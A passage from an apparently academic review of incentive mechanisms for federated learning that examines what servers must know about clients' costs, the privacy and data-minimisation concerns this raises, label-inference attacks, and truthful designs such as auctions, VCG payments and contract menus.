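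Mistakes about individual clients can cause longer delays. Suppose a server in the CPU-price game has a budget of 100, the energy coefficient is 0.5, and one client's task takes 1 unit of work while the other's takes 2. If the server estimates that both tasks take 1 unit, it offers each client a price of 7.07. The client with the longer task runs at half the expected speed and has twice as much to do, so it takes four times as long as expected. The server waits an average of 0.59 for both clients to finish, instead of the expected 0.21.

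With the right information, the server would have offered about 5.3 to one client and 12 to the other, for an average wait of 0.40. The mistake makes every round 48% longer but also leaves a quarter of the budget unspent. A server that splits one reward can't make this mistake, because it doesn't have to match prices to clients.

### When clients must know about one another

In the CPU-price game, a client needs to know only its own price and costs. In the participation-price game, it also needs to know its share of all the data and a few figures about the training. It does not need to know what the other clients choose. Their participation affects its payoff by improving the model, but does not change how much it gains by joining more often.

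Sharing a reward is different. If the other clients use $Y$ units of data in total, client $n$ does best to use

$$x_n = \sqrt{\frac{\tau Y}{c_n}} - Y,$$

provided that this is positive. The client has to choose $x_n$ without seeing $Y$, so it must predict the others' choices, and for that it needs to know something about their costs.

If the client with a unit cost of 1.5 wrongly assumes that its rival has the same cost, it uses 0.75 units of data instead of 0.60. If the rival still uses 0.22, the mistaken client's profit falls only slightly, from 2.38 to 2.34, but the rival's falls from 0.33 to 0.14. The server's payoff rises to 2.30. So a server that knew every client's cost exactly could still predict the result badly if the clients were wrong about each other.

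Clients can get around this by inferring their rivals' costs from the reward. A client that knows the server's payoff function can subtract the reward of 4.5 from 10 and conclude that the two costs add up to 5.5. Cao, Gao and Huang (2025), in *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, give clients a formula of this kind. It uses the announced reward, the server's valuation of data and the client's own cost, and requires no other information about rivals.

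The clients' inference is only as accurate as the server's information. If the server wrongly believes the costs add up to 7.5 and offers 2.5, both clients conclude that the sum is 7.5 and overestimate each other's costs. They then supply 0.42 units of data instead of 0.45. The server's payoff falls to 1.02, so its loss nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%.

Two recent games use "incomplete information" to mean that clients lack information about each other. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning*, a client doesn't know how much data the others hold. In *FEDBUD*, it doesn't know the total of the others' contributions, which combine data with privacy. Both games replace the unknown total with an estimate. *FEDBUD* starts with a guess, works out every client's choice, and uses the resulting total as the next guess, repeating this until the total converges.

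Game theorists normally use "imperfect information" for ignorance of the other players' current choices and "incomplete information" for ignorance of their payoff functions. The distinction matters here because the estimate doesn't reduce what the server has to know. The formula for the server's payment in *FEDBUD* still contains every client's unit costs of computing and of privacy risk. Somebody also has to work out the clients' choices at each step of the search, which requires either the same private costs or repeated replies from every client. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya similarly mix the two concepts when they define complete information as knowledge of the other players' strategies as well as their payoffs and costs.

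### What recent papers assume

Cao and colleagues do describe how the server learns the costs. Their clients are organisations that buy data from workers, and each one broadcasts its unit cost to the server, which adds up the figures and calculates the reward. The algorithm does not check whether the figures are true.

It also suggests that clients may not know their own costs in advance. An organisation finds out what its workers charge only by recruiting them, so it starts with a guess, updates it after each attempt and broadcasts again. In an experiment with four organisations, one dropped out after the first round and the others settled after about ten. The organisations also have a fixed cost, set at 4 in the experiments, but it doesn't affect whether they drop out. An organisation leaves only if the formula gives zero as the amount of data it should use, so it could stay while losing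 money.

In other papers, the clients' costs simply appear in the server's formula. In Lee and colleagues' game, the server uses each client's energy cost and the weight that client puts on money. They leave private information to future work, perhaps with a Bayesian game or reinforcement learning. In FLamma, Javaherian and colleagues' game without money, the server can measure how close a client's model is to the shared one because it receives both. But the best decay factor also depends on the client's cost for each pass through the data. Javaherian and colleagues list the difficulty of measuring contributions as a limitation, but they don't mention the costs.

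In *CoSIFL* (2025), which combines payments with differential privacy, the server's choice depends on each client's response time, the cost of using its data, the noise it adds for privacy, and how much its data differs from other clients' data. Even with all this information, the exact equilibrium would be hard to find, so the paper proposes an approximation. It fixes the number of training rounds, finds the best reward for that number, and repeats this for every feasible number of rounds.

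FedUCA, a scheme without payments, has the most explicit account of how the information reaches the server. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme, which is designed for organisations that will leave if the shared model doesn't serve them well. The server makes the shared model by averaging the organisations' models, and it decides how much weight each one gets. An organisation that knows its current weight can subtract its own contribution from the shared model, add it back at various other weights, and test each mixture on data it has set aside.

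The result is a curve of accuracy against weight. The organisation sends the server the curve's parameters and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for weights that keep every organisation above its minimum. Including the minimum accounts for the decision to join, which a response function alone would leave out. However, Yashwanth and colleagues state that they assume truthful reporting, and an organisation that wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate its minimum.

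These papers present the problem differently, but none gives the server a way to learn a client's costs other than assuming them or trusting the client's report. It is a separate question whether clients should have to reveal their costs at all.

### Complete information as a benchmark

The best defence of assuming complete information is that it is meant as a benchmark, not a description of a working system. Economists often solve a problem with full knowledge first, to find what an ideal buyer could achieve, and then measure how far a more realistic scheme falls short. Luo and colleagues' footnote can be read this way, since it treats what a contribution is worth and what the server knows as separate questions.

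Zhan and colleagues solved the shared-reward game with "full information", then used the solution to judge software that had to learn the reward without knowing the clients' costs. Zeng and colleagues describe a study by Ding and colleagues that compares three cases. In the first, the server knows every client's type. In the second, it cannot tell which client has which type. In the third, it is uncertain about the types themselves and can only minimise its expected cost. Comparing such cases shows how much the server loses by not having the missing information.

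The defence is weaker where a paper considers only the ideal case and compares it with simple alternatives. Luo and colleagues' prices made training much faster than a uniform price did, but the calculation used four private facts about each of the 40 clients. A uniform price doesn't depend on facts about individual clients. Some of the improvement therefore comes from information that a real server might not have, and the experiment can't show how much would remain if the server had to estimate clients' costs.

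The shared-reward solution is also an odd benchmark, because a server with full information would have no reason to split a reward in proportion to data. In the two-client example, splitting the reward earns the server 1.48. If the server knew that the cheaper client's unit cost was 1.5, it could make that client a take-it-or-leave-it offer of slightly more than 8.5 for 5.67 units of data. The client would accept, assuming it had that much data, and the server's payoff would be about 10.5. This is closer to Ding and colleagues' ideal case, in which the server minimises its cost subject only to the condition that no client loses by taking part. The proportional split therefore gives up most of the possible gain even when the server makes no mistake about costs.

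## Does this knowledge conflict with keeping data local?

None of the three main games requires clients to share their training data, so a server could know every client's costs and preferences without violating data locality. Whether that is good enough depends on whether federated learning is meant only to keep raw data with the client, or also to ensure that the server learns as little as possible about its clients.

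### What federated learning promises

McMahan and colleagues make both promises in the founding paper on federated learning. The narrow promise is that a client's training data is "never uploaded to the server". They also present their method as an application of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the information it needs for a particular purpose. They take this principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy.

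Suppose a hospital tells the server that 40% of its scans show tumours. No scan has left the hospital, so the data is still local in the narrow sense. But the server doesn't need this figure to average the hospitals' models, so asking for it goes against data minimisation.

Later statements emphasise minimisation more. Avent and colleagues want updates to contain only the information necessary for the learning task, and the server to combine them as early as possible. Daly and colleagues extend the principle to every actor at every point in the system. In their account, systems before about 2020 kept data on the device and sent the server focused updates. After that, cryptography could also hide individual updates from the company running the training. Their goal from 2025 onwards allows data to leave the device, as long as only approved programs can use it.

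Google's researchers have thus begun to drop the narrow promise while making minimisation stricter. A payment scheme that keeps only the narrow promise therefore lacks the protection they have strengthened.

Data minimisation depends on the purpose, however. A server that only trains a model does not need to know clients' electricity costs, but one that also pays the clients might. The test is then whether it could pay them using less information. A uniform price would require less, but Luo and colleagues found that training took much longer with it than with individual prices.

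### What the inputs could reveal

A server might use three kinds of information to set payments: statistics of the client's data, facts about the client's device or organisation, and the client's preferences.

The statistics include the size of the dataset, the size of its gradients and the mix of its labels, which are the answers a model learns to predict, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". In a diabetes app, the number of records could show how often the owner measures their blood sugar. A hospital's number of scans of a rare disease could show what share of patients with that disease it treats. Large gradients suggest that the data differs from what the model has learned so far, for example because the owner types in a minority dialect.

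The label mix can reveal more. Avent and colleagues mention that some emoji are popular with one demographic but not others, and that kangaroos live only in Australia or zoos. The labels on a phone could therefore suggest its owner's age group or country. The three main games don't use the label mix, but CoSIFL, which combines payments with differential privacy, uses a measure of how much each client's data differs from the others'.

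Facts about a device seem less sensitive. A chip's energy coefficient and maximum speed mostly show which phone it is in, and so roughly what the owner paid for it. But the CPU-price game also uses the number of cycles in each client's task, which depends on how much data the client has. If the server's training program takes 20 million cycles per example, the server can work out, without asking, that a client with a task of 6 billion cycles has 300 examples.

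The times at which a phone is available can also reveal roughly where its owner is. Phones usually train at night, when they are charging and idle, and Avent and colleagues point out that local time corresponds directly to longitude. McMahan and colleagues expected speakers of American and British English to plug in their phones at different times.

Preferences may be the most personal of the three classes. A phone owner who accepts very low payments may need the money. A bank that highly values a shared fraud model probably struggles to detect fraud on its own, which its competitors would like to know. Preferences can also contain statistics about the data. In FedUCA, the scheme for organisations that will leave if the model serves them badly, each organisation describes its needs with an accuracy curve measured on its own records.

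A server that wants to spy on its clients would find it especially useful to know how much each one cares about privacy. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives each client three weights that add up to one, for model quality, privacy loss and the cost of protection. The server in this game follows the training rules but tries to recover clients' data, weighing what it would learn against the cost of the attack. If it knew the weights, it could pick out the clients that care least about privacy, which would presumably protect themselves least. But the game assumes incomplete information, and no player knows the others' exact payoffs or even its own.

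*IntraShuffler* (2026) describes a related risk. Clients that choose weaker differential privacy add less noise to their updates, so an attacker can more easily link those updates across rounds, even when they are anonymous.

### What a server can infer without asking

A server may be able to infer some of the statistics from the updates clients already send. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for inferring the mix of labels in a client's data. The attack assumes that the server follows the training rules and has some other data with the same labels.

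The server first estimates how much data the client has. It trains an imitation client on its own data, compares the size of the resulting gradient with the real client's, and doubles or halves the imitation's dataset until the gradient sizes roughly match. It then creates many imitation clients with about that much data and different label mixes. After every round, it tests how well each one's model recognises each label. A model does worse on labels it has seen few examples of, so its scores reflect the label mix. The server trains a neural network on the imitation clients to predict the mix from the scores, then applies it to the scores of the real client's model.

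Ma and colleagues trained the attack on 900 simulated clients and tested it on 300 others, each with 3,000 to 5,000 examples. They measured error by adding up the differences between each label's predicted and true shares. The error was between 0.06 and 0.11 on four datasets whose labels they had spread unevenly across clients. An error of 0.10 means the attack put 5% of a client's data under the wrong label.

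Adding noise through differential privacy offered limited protection. Lower values of its setting, $\varepsilon$, mean more noise. The error was about 0.15 at $\varepsilon = 5$ and about 0.25 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the stricter setting also cut the model's accuracy from 86% to 50%. *QuanText* (2026) cites earlier studies in which differential privacy only weakly protected the overall proportions of a dataset. The method is meant to hide individual records, and removing one patient from a hospital's 4,000 hardly changes the share with tumours.

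The first step of the attack is a problem for the participation-price game. If clients report the sizes of their gradients, as Luo and colleagues suggest, they may also give away the sizes of their datasets. (The estimate relies on smaller datasets having smaller gradients. Ma and colleagues observed this pattern, but one of the formulas they use to explain it implies the opposite, so it may not hold for every model.)

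A similar attack had more mixed results on models trained on graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. *Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients over 50 rounds and gave the server 20% of each dataset to build its imitations. When the labels were spread at random, the error was between 0.09 and 0.23 on the same measure, compared with 0.34 to 1.05 for random guesses. The attack also scored 0.97 to 0.99 on cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, but poor guesses can score high on this measure too, and random guesses reached 0.92 on one of the datasets.

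Against clients whose data all had the same label, the attack scored between 0.39 and 0.78, and random guesses beat it on two of the four datasets. A server can do much better if it breaks the rules, as in *EC-LDA* (2025), where it manipulates the model before sending it out so that the clients' replies reveal more. Nakarmi and colleagues found that this attack scored at least 0.998 in every setting, including with single-label clients. But the manipulation also makes the trained model less accurate, and clients are more likely to notice it.

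In federated distillation, clients share their models' predictions on public data instead of model updates. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) describes how a server can also infer the label mix from these predictions.

These experiments were simulations, and real training may be harder to attack. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) reports that earlier label inference attacks performed poorly when clients went through their data several times in slightly larger batches. More importantly, all of these attacks need an individual client's output. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates and cannot tell which client's labels contributed what to it.

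Payments can conflict with secure aggregation. In the architecture that Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe, the server evaluates each client's update to calculate its reward, which it cannot do if it sees only the sum of the updates. They ask that the payment system not compromise the privacy assurances of federated learning, but giving up secure aggregation would weaken those assurances. Most of the privacy loss would then come from how the server measures contributions, not from its knowledge of clients' costs.

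### The case against a conflict

The server's knowledge of its clients probably isn't a problem. Ordinary federated averaging already weights each client by the size of its dataset, so paying by the amount of data seems to give the server no new information.

An update also contains far more information than a cost. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise digits has 1,663,370 parameters, so at four bytes each, an update takes up 6.7 megabytes. A unit cost fits into four bytes. It would be strange for a client to trust the server with the update but not the cost.

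Buyers in other markets often learn their suppliers' costs. For example, a builder on a cost-plus contract has to show the customer its bills, and few people would call that an invasion of privacy.

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that even a successful attack poses no significant privacy risk if it infers only a general property of a dataset, because that reveals hardly anything about any particular person in it. One example is an attack that finds out whether a classifier learned from noisy images. If this argument is right, clients should also be able to disclose such properties in return for payment without significant privacy risk.

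The argument from averaging is the easiest to answer, because the server doesn't need to know the individual sizes. Each client can multiply its version of the model by its number of examples and submit both the result and the number through secure aggregation. The server then learns only

$$\sum_k n_k w^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k n_k,$$

and divides the first by the second. If one phone has 300 examples and another has 100, the server learns that there are 400. To pay each phone for its data, it would have to know the separate numbers.

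Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates, so a reported cost may be the most revealing thing the server knows about a client. If the server can read a client's updates, they are a greater privacy concern than its costs.

To pay clients, the server must also be able to identify them. McMahan and colleagues point out that a server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so phones could send their updates through an anonymity network such as Tor. To set individual prices, however, the server has to link each phone to its costs. Cross-device systems normally have no client identifiers, and adding them could harm privacy more than disclosing any figure in the pricing formula.

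The comparison with other markets is convincing for companies, because a company that reveals its costs loses bargaining power. In the shared-reward example, a server that knew the cheaper client's unit cost could offer that client a deal with almost no profit. Companies therefore have a good commercial reason to keep their costs secret, but it has little to do with keeping data local.

Domingo-Ferrer's argument also works better for organisations than for phones, as he acknowledges. If a phone holds only its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is also a property of the owner. *FedMeNF* (2025) tests for this kind of leak with an attack in which the server tries to tell from a client's model whether the client's owner drives a sedan, an SUV or a coupe.

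He also notes that if everyone in a dataset has the same disease, learning that a person is in it reveals that they have the disease. The same reasoning applies to label mixes. A clinic that reports 100% positive cases has disclosed the diagnosis of every patient the server knows is in the data.

Small datasets are also risky because they can make clients easier to attack. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) found this in experiments on predicting income, where the models of clients with less data fit the individual records more closely. One of the attacks did little better than guessing against clients with more than 20,000 data points. A server that knows the size of each dataset can therefore tell which clients are easier to attack.

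### What the law counts as personal data

EU law also treats people and organisations differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect.

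A phone owner's estimated cost is therefore very probably personal data once the server links it to an account and uses it to set that owner's price, even if the estimate is wrong. Predicting how the owner will respond also comes close to profiling, which under the regulation includes automated predictions of a person's economic situation, preferences or behaviour. California's consumer privacy law similarly counts inferences used to build a profile of a consumer's preferences as personal information.

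A company's computing costs are not normally personal data, because the GDPR covers only data about natural persons. A large hospital's label mix usually isn't personal data either, because it describes thousands of patients together. The hospital may still regard it as a trade secret.

A server may still collect personal data if it has a legal basis, such as consent, and follows the other rules. One of these rules is data minimisation. *Federated learning supporting data minimization in AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes it as a basic principle of privacy laws around the world. The GDPR's version limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose it is collected for.

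The server's operator could give payment as its purpose for collecting each owner's costs, but it would have to explain why it needs them when a uniform price would also get everyone paid. It could answer that knowing the costs makes training faster, though a regulator might not find that sufficient for something like a keyboard model.

### Which inputs breach which promise

The table applies the stricter meaning of data minimisation, under which the server should learn about individual clients only what it needs for training.

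| Information the server obtains | Narrow promise | Data minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Label mix, if all of a client's records have the same label | Breached in effect | Breached |
| Label mix of a varied dataset | Kept | Breached |
| A client's dataset size or gradient sizes | Kept | Breached |
| A client's computing cost, task length or hours of availability | Kept | Breached |
| The value a client places on the model, money or privacy | Kept | Breached |
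| Totals across many clients, such as the sum of their unit costs | Kept | Kept, if the server cannot recover the individual figures |
| The server's own valuation of data, or the cycles its program takes per example | Kept | Kept |

Of the kinds of knowledge the server might need, only statistics about a client's data can break the narrow promise that training data stays local. If the server knows that a client has 300 records and that all of them have a particular label, it knows every label in the dataset. Labels are part of the training data, so this reveals as much about them as uploading them would.

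Disclosing other statistics breaches only data minimisation, and how much this matters depends on the client. Disclosing the number of records does little harm among a few hospitals that already know each other's approximate size. A phone's dataset describes one person, so the server should have a better reason for requesting statistics about it.

Revealing most facts about a device is only a minor breach of privacy. Instead of learning each phone's cost, the server could use the typical cost for that model, which it can measure on its own phone. It should be more careful with how long a phone's tasks take, which reveals the size of the dataset, and with the hours when the phone is available, which reveal roughly where it is.

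Training does not use clients' preferences. A server that collects them to set prices gains a bargaining advantage over the client, and may also learn which clients are least protected. Collecting preferences is the clearest breach of data minimisation, although no training data leaves the client.

If payment counts as part of the task, some of these breaches become defensible, but only where a scheme that needs less information would do clearly worse. The shared-reward game looks promising in this respect, because its best reward depends on the sum of the active clients' unit costs and not on the individual figures. As published, though, it doesn't keep those figures private. Zhan and colleagues say that clients hide their decisions from one another because of privacy concerns, but the server has to know how much data each client used in order to divide the reward. It can then calculate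 each active client's cost as

$$c_n = \frac{\tau}{X}\left(1 - \frac{x_n}{X}\right).$$

With a reward of 4.5 and contributions of 0.60 and 0.22, this gives the original unit costs of 1.5 and 4, apart from rounding.

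## Can clients be induced to reveal their costs truthfully?

If a server simply asks clients for their costs, they have a good reason to exaggerate. In the CPU-price game with $K$ identical clients, each client receives an equal share $B/K$ of the budget, spends half of it on energy and keeps $B/(2K)$. Suppose all of them claim four times their real cost, and then run only as fast as clients with that cost would. The price grows with the square root of the cost, so it doubles. Each client runs at half its former speed and still receives $B/K$. It spends only a quarter as much on energy, because the energy cost grows with the square of the speed. Its profit rises to

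$$\frac{B}{K} - \frac{B}{8K} = \frac{7B}{8K}.$$

The server gets half the computing power for the same money.

The clients don't have to conspire. Suppose there are two, each with a task of 1 unit and an energy coefficient of 0.5, and the server has a budget of 100. The table shows one client's profit when it reports its energy coefficient honestly and when it reports four times the true value.

| This client | The other client is honest | The other client exaggerates |
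|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25 | 17 |
| Exaggerates | 57 | 44 |

A client gains by exaggerating its costs whatever the other client does. It gains most when the other client does not exaggerate, because the server then shifts money to the client that appears inefficient to keep it from delaying the round.

Such lies are hard to catch. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of firms that pool their graphics chips to train a model. Each firm has its own vendor prices and maintenance bills, and a coordinator could check their reported costs only through expensive audits.

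The alternative is to design the payments so that lying doesn't pay. A scheme has incentive compatibility if a client does best by reporting its type truthfully or by choosing the offer meant for it. It also needs individual rationality, which means that no client loses by taking part. Without that, honest clients would leave. (A uniform price that ignores what clients report gives them no reason to lie, but the server can't use it to treat clients differently.)

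### Auctions

Suppose the server wants one client to do a job that three clients could do, at costs of €3, €5 and €8. In a reverse auction, each client names the lowest payment it would accept, and the lowest bid wins. If the winner received its own bid, the cheapest client would try to bid just under €5.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a way round this by paying the winner the second-lowest bid. A client's bid then decides whether it wins, but not how much it gets. The cheapest client receives €5 whether it bids €3 or €4.50, and if it bids €6 it loses the job and a profit of €2. The client with a cost of €5 could win by bidding €2, but it would receive only €3.

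More complicated auctions can use the same principle. *CARE* (2025), which concerns buyers with limited budgets, proves an auction truthful by checking two conditions. A winner must still win if it lowers its bid, and its payment must equal the highest bid that would still have won. In the example, that bid is €5.

Truthful bidding costs the server money, since it pays €5 for a job that costs the client €3. The server also needs competition, because if it has to hire all three clients, there is no losing bid to set the price. A consortium that needs every hospital's records would have the same problem. Bidders can also collude. If the client with a cost of €5 bids €7.90 as a favour, the winner receives €2.90 more, which the two can share. Zeng and colleagues list resistance to collusion as a separate property, because incentive compatibility covers only clients that lie on their own.

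Auctions work less well when the server also relies on clients' claims about their data. Suppose the server can hire only one of two clients. It values the first client's data at 10 and the second's at 7, and their costs are 3 and 2. The first client wins because it offers a surplus of 7, compared with 5 from the second. It would still have won with any cost up to 5, so it receives 5. This payment rule comes from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, the general form of Vickrey's design, and it makes the client honest about its cost. But if the value of 10 comes from the client's own description of its data, the client can convince the server that the data is worth 12 and raise its payment to 7.

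*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction for smart vehicles based on the VCG design. Each vehicle reports how many examples it has in every category when it first joins, along with its energy use and the state of its wireless connection. To balance the training data, the server favours vehicles with many examples from categories that have been underrepresented so far. Selected vehicles pay a deposit, which discourages them from dropping out before they deliver their updates.

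Tan and colleagues prove that their auction is incentive compatible. They also argue that a vehicle can't tell which false data counts would be profitable, because it doesn't know what data the others hold or which vehicles the server selected before. That makes lying risky, which is a weaker protection than making it unprofitable. The auction also reduces privacy, because the counts per category reveal the vehicle's label mix.

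### Paying each client exactly what its data costs

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) proposes payments for clients that might lie about their data rather than their costs. Each client wants a model whose error on its own kind of data is very likely to be below some target. A planner decides how many examples each client must contribute so that all of them reach the target at a low total cost. The planner needs to know how the clients' data differ, and a client could misdescribe its data to get a smaller quota.

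Under their pay-what-you-contribute rule, a client with quota $m_i$ and cost $c_i$ per example receives

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is a constant that does not depend on the client's report. If reaching the target is worth 1 to the client, its payoff is

$$a_i - c_i m_i + p_i = a_i + C_i,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. The quota has dropped out. A hospital that must label 500 scans does no worse than one that must label 50, so neither gains from a smaller quota. An honest report guarantees that the model will be good enough, and a false one might spoil it. Some lies would do the liar no harm, but none can help.

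The rule works because the planner already knows every $c_i$. Procaccia and colleagues consider this assumption natural where a platform posts a fixed price per labelled example or meters the computing. If hospitals reported their own costs, one that spends €2 per scan could claim €3 and earn €1 on every scan. The rule therefore can't help a server that doesn't know the clients' costs, like the one in the CPU-price game.

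The planner must also be able to enforce clients' quotas, and every client must be able to reach the target alone for less than the target is worth to it. Clients keep their records to themselves, but each must report how often every pair of candidate models would disagree on its data. With 1,000 candidates, that could be up to a million numbers.

Someone also has to fund the payments. The planner can recover some of the money by making $C_i$ negative, which amounts to charging a membership fee. A hospital that would spend 0.6 to reach the target alone should be willing to pay up to 0.6 to join. But the planner can't calculate this limit from the hospital's own report, because the hospital would then describe its data as easy to learn from to lower its fee.

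A VCG payment would also make clients honest here, but it requires finding the lowest-cost quotas. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They use an approximation instead, and show that for two clients, under certain conditions, pay-what-you-contribute is then the only truthful rule among those in which a client's report affects its payment only through the quotas.

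### Letting clients choose from a menu

The server can avoid asking for costs by publishing a menu of offers, each with an amount of work and a payment, and letting each client choose one. To design a good menu, the server needs to know which types of client exist and how likely each type is, but not which client has which type.

Suppose the server deals with one client, whose cost per unit of data is either 1 or 2 with even odds. The server values $x$ units at $4\sqrt{x}$. If it knows the cost $c$, it buys until another unit would be worth only what it costs:

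$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{x}} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{4}{c^2}.$$

The server buys 4 units from a cheap client for 4, or 1 unit from a costly client for 2. Its profit is 4 with the cheap client and 2 with the costly one, so its expected profit is 3 when the two types are equally likely. In both cases the client only covers its costs.

If the server doesn't know the client's cost and publishes both offers, a low-cost client will take the smaller one. The single unit costs it 1 to produce and it is paid 2, so it keeps 1, whereas the larger offer would leave it with nothing. The server could prevent this by paying 5 for the 4 units, but it does better if it also makes the smaller offer less attractive.

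Let $x_L$ be the amount meant for a cheap client and $x_H$ the amount meant for a costly one. The server must pay $2x_H$ for the smaller amount to cover a costly client's costs. A cheap client that took this offer would keep $x_H$, so the server must pay at least $x_L + x_H$ for the larger amount. Its expected profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(4\sqrt{x_L} - x_L - x_H\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(4\sqrt{x_H} - 2x_H\right),$$

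which is largest at $x_L = 4$ and $x_H = 4/9$. The menu is then 4 units for 4.44 or 0.44 units for 0.89. A cheap client earns 4/9 from either offer, so the server could add a cent to the larger payment to settle the matter. A costly client breaks even on the smaller offer and would lose 3.56 on the larger one.

| What the server does | Its expected profit | A cheap client's profit |
|---|---|---|
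| Knows the cost and makes the matching offer | 3.00 | 0 |
| Offers 1 unit for 2, which either type accepts | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Offers 4 units for 4, which only a cheap client accepts | 2.00 | 0 |
| Offers 4 units for 5 or 1 unit for 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Offers 4 units for 4.44 or 0.44 units for 0.89 | 2.67 | 0.44 |

The cheap client's 4/9 is an information rent, the extra profit it keeps because the server does not know its type. On average, this rent accounts for 0.22 of the 0.33 that the server loses by not knowing clients' types. The other 0.11 goes to nobody, because the server buys less than half a unit from a costly client even though a whole unit would be worth its cost. The server holds back because a bigger offer to the costly client would raise the cheap client's rent.

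The rent is the client's financial gain from keeping its cost secret. If the server discovered that this client's cost was low, it would still buy 4 units and train on the same records, but it would pay 4 instead of 4.44.

High-cost clients have no such reason for secrecy, since they break even either way. Wang and colleagues prove that the highest-cost participants in their model never earn a rent either. Their willingness to disclose could reduce what other clients are paid. If the server offers a small bonus for proof of high costs, such as an electricity bill, high-cost clients will take it. The server can then infer that a client who provides no proof has low costs, and pay it less.

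Wang and colleagues study menus that reward participants with models instead of money. A coordinator that knows everyone's costs would give all participants the best model, because copies are free, and require as much data from each as it is willing to contribute. If costs are private, the coordinator may have to give higher-cost participants a deliberately weakened model to keep lower-cost participants from overstating their costs to contribute less. Only the participants with the lowest costs are sure to get the best model.

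They limit the menu to one offer per type, which leaves the coordinator no worse off. By the revelation principle, a simpler scheme in which honesty is each client's best choice can achieve whatever a more elaborate scheme can achieve with clients who bluff.

### The first menus for federated learning

*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) contains one of the earliest menus of offers for federated learning. Each offer pairs a processor speed with a reward, and a client's type is the quality of its data. In the model, a phone with good data needs fewer passes over it, so it uses less energy at any given speed. An offer that requires a higher speed can therefore be worthwhile for its owner, and the server never has to inspect the data.

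Their simulation had 100 phones of ten equally likely types. They report that the menu earned the server more than a Stackelberg game did, but this result depends on what the leader in that game may offer. A leader that knew each phone's type and could make any offer could copy the menu, so it could earn at least as much.

*Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) examines how much worse off the server is without each piece of information about its clients. In the paper's model, a client's type consists of its cost per unit of data and the time it takes to send an update. Besides complete information, the paper considers weakly incomplete information, where the server knows how many clients of each type there are but not the type of any particular client, and strongly incomplete information, where it knows only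 the probability of each type.

They found that weakly incomplete information costs the server nothing extra. The server buys only from the type with the best combination of cost and speed. It sets a deadline that this type can just meet and pays this type's cost. No cheaper client can meet the deadline, because the server would have chosen that client's type instead, so no client is paid more than its cost.

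This result assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, so the server can ignore every other type. If the server also needs records from high-cost hospitals, it has to make an offer they will accept, and lower-cost hospitals then earn a rent on that offer, as in the example above.

If the server knows only the probability of each client type, an offer aimed at the preferred type may attract nobody. With five equally likely types, the chance that nobody has the preferred type is 51% among 3 clients and 0.4% among 25. Ding and colleagues therefore had the server make one offer to a wider group of types when there were few clients. In one simulation with 3 clients, the offer included four of the five types and left out the third-best, whose high unit cost would have raised the payment to everyone. The extra cost of not knowing how many clients are of each type disappears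 as the number of clients grows.

They report that their menus cut the server's costs by up to 74% compared with a uniform offer. That was an easy comparison, because the uniform offer's deadline was set for the slowest type of client and its reward covered the type with the highest costs. *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* (Luo, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023), an overview that Ding co-wrote, gives maximum savings of 34% to 37% compared with three schemes from other papers.

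*A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses effort as well as data quality. A client pays a registration fee and receives a reward only if the model it submits passes an accuracy test. A client with better data is more likely to pass, so it prefers an offer with a higher fee and a higher reward. The fee also discourages clients from signing up and then making no effort, because they could lose money. Phone owners seem unlikely to pay such a fee, though hospitals might.

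Their published solution sets each reward equal to the server's revenue from that client's model, so the rewards don't depend on the odds. This is correct only for the best type. For the others, the server would do better with a lower reward, for the same reason that it bought less from the costly client in the example. With the ten equally likely types in their experiment, the reward for the lowest type should be about 10% lower.

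### Setting one price from the odds

A menu is harder to explain to phone owners than a single price. In Bayesian pricing, the server chooses the payment that does best on average, given the probability of each client type. In the example, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer earns the server at most 2, compared with 2.67 from the menu, but the client only has to say yes or no. The client also has no reason to answer falsely, unless it expects to return and refuses to drive up later offers.

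*DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses such offers when clients arrive one at a time and the server merges each update immediately. A client's cost depends on its own computing resources, which the server doesn't know, and on the bandwidth it will get, which the client doesn't know. The server therefore chooses both a reward and how much to reveal about the bandwidth, a strategic release of information that economists call Bayesian persuasion.

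The server starts without the odds and estimates them from the clients' answers. It can do this because the cost formula is public and the same for everyone. In one of their tests, the cost is

$$(1-\theta)^2(1.2-\mu)^2,$$

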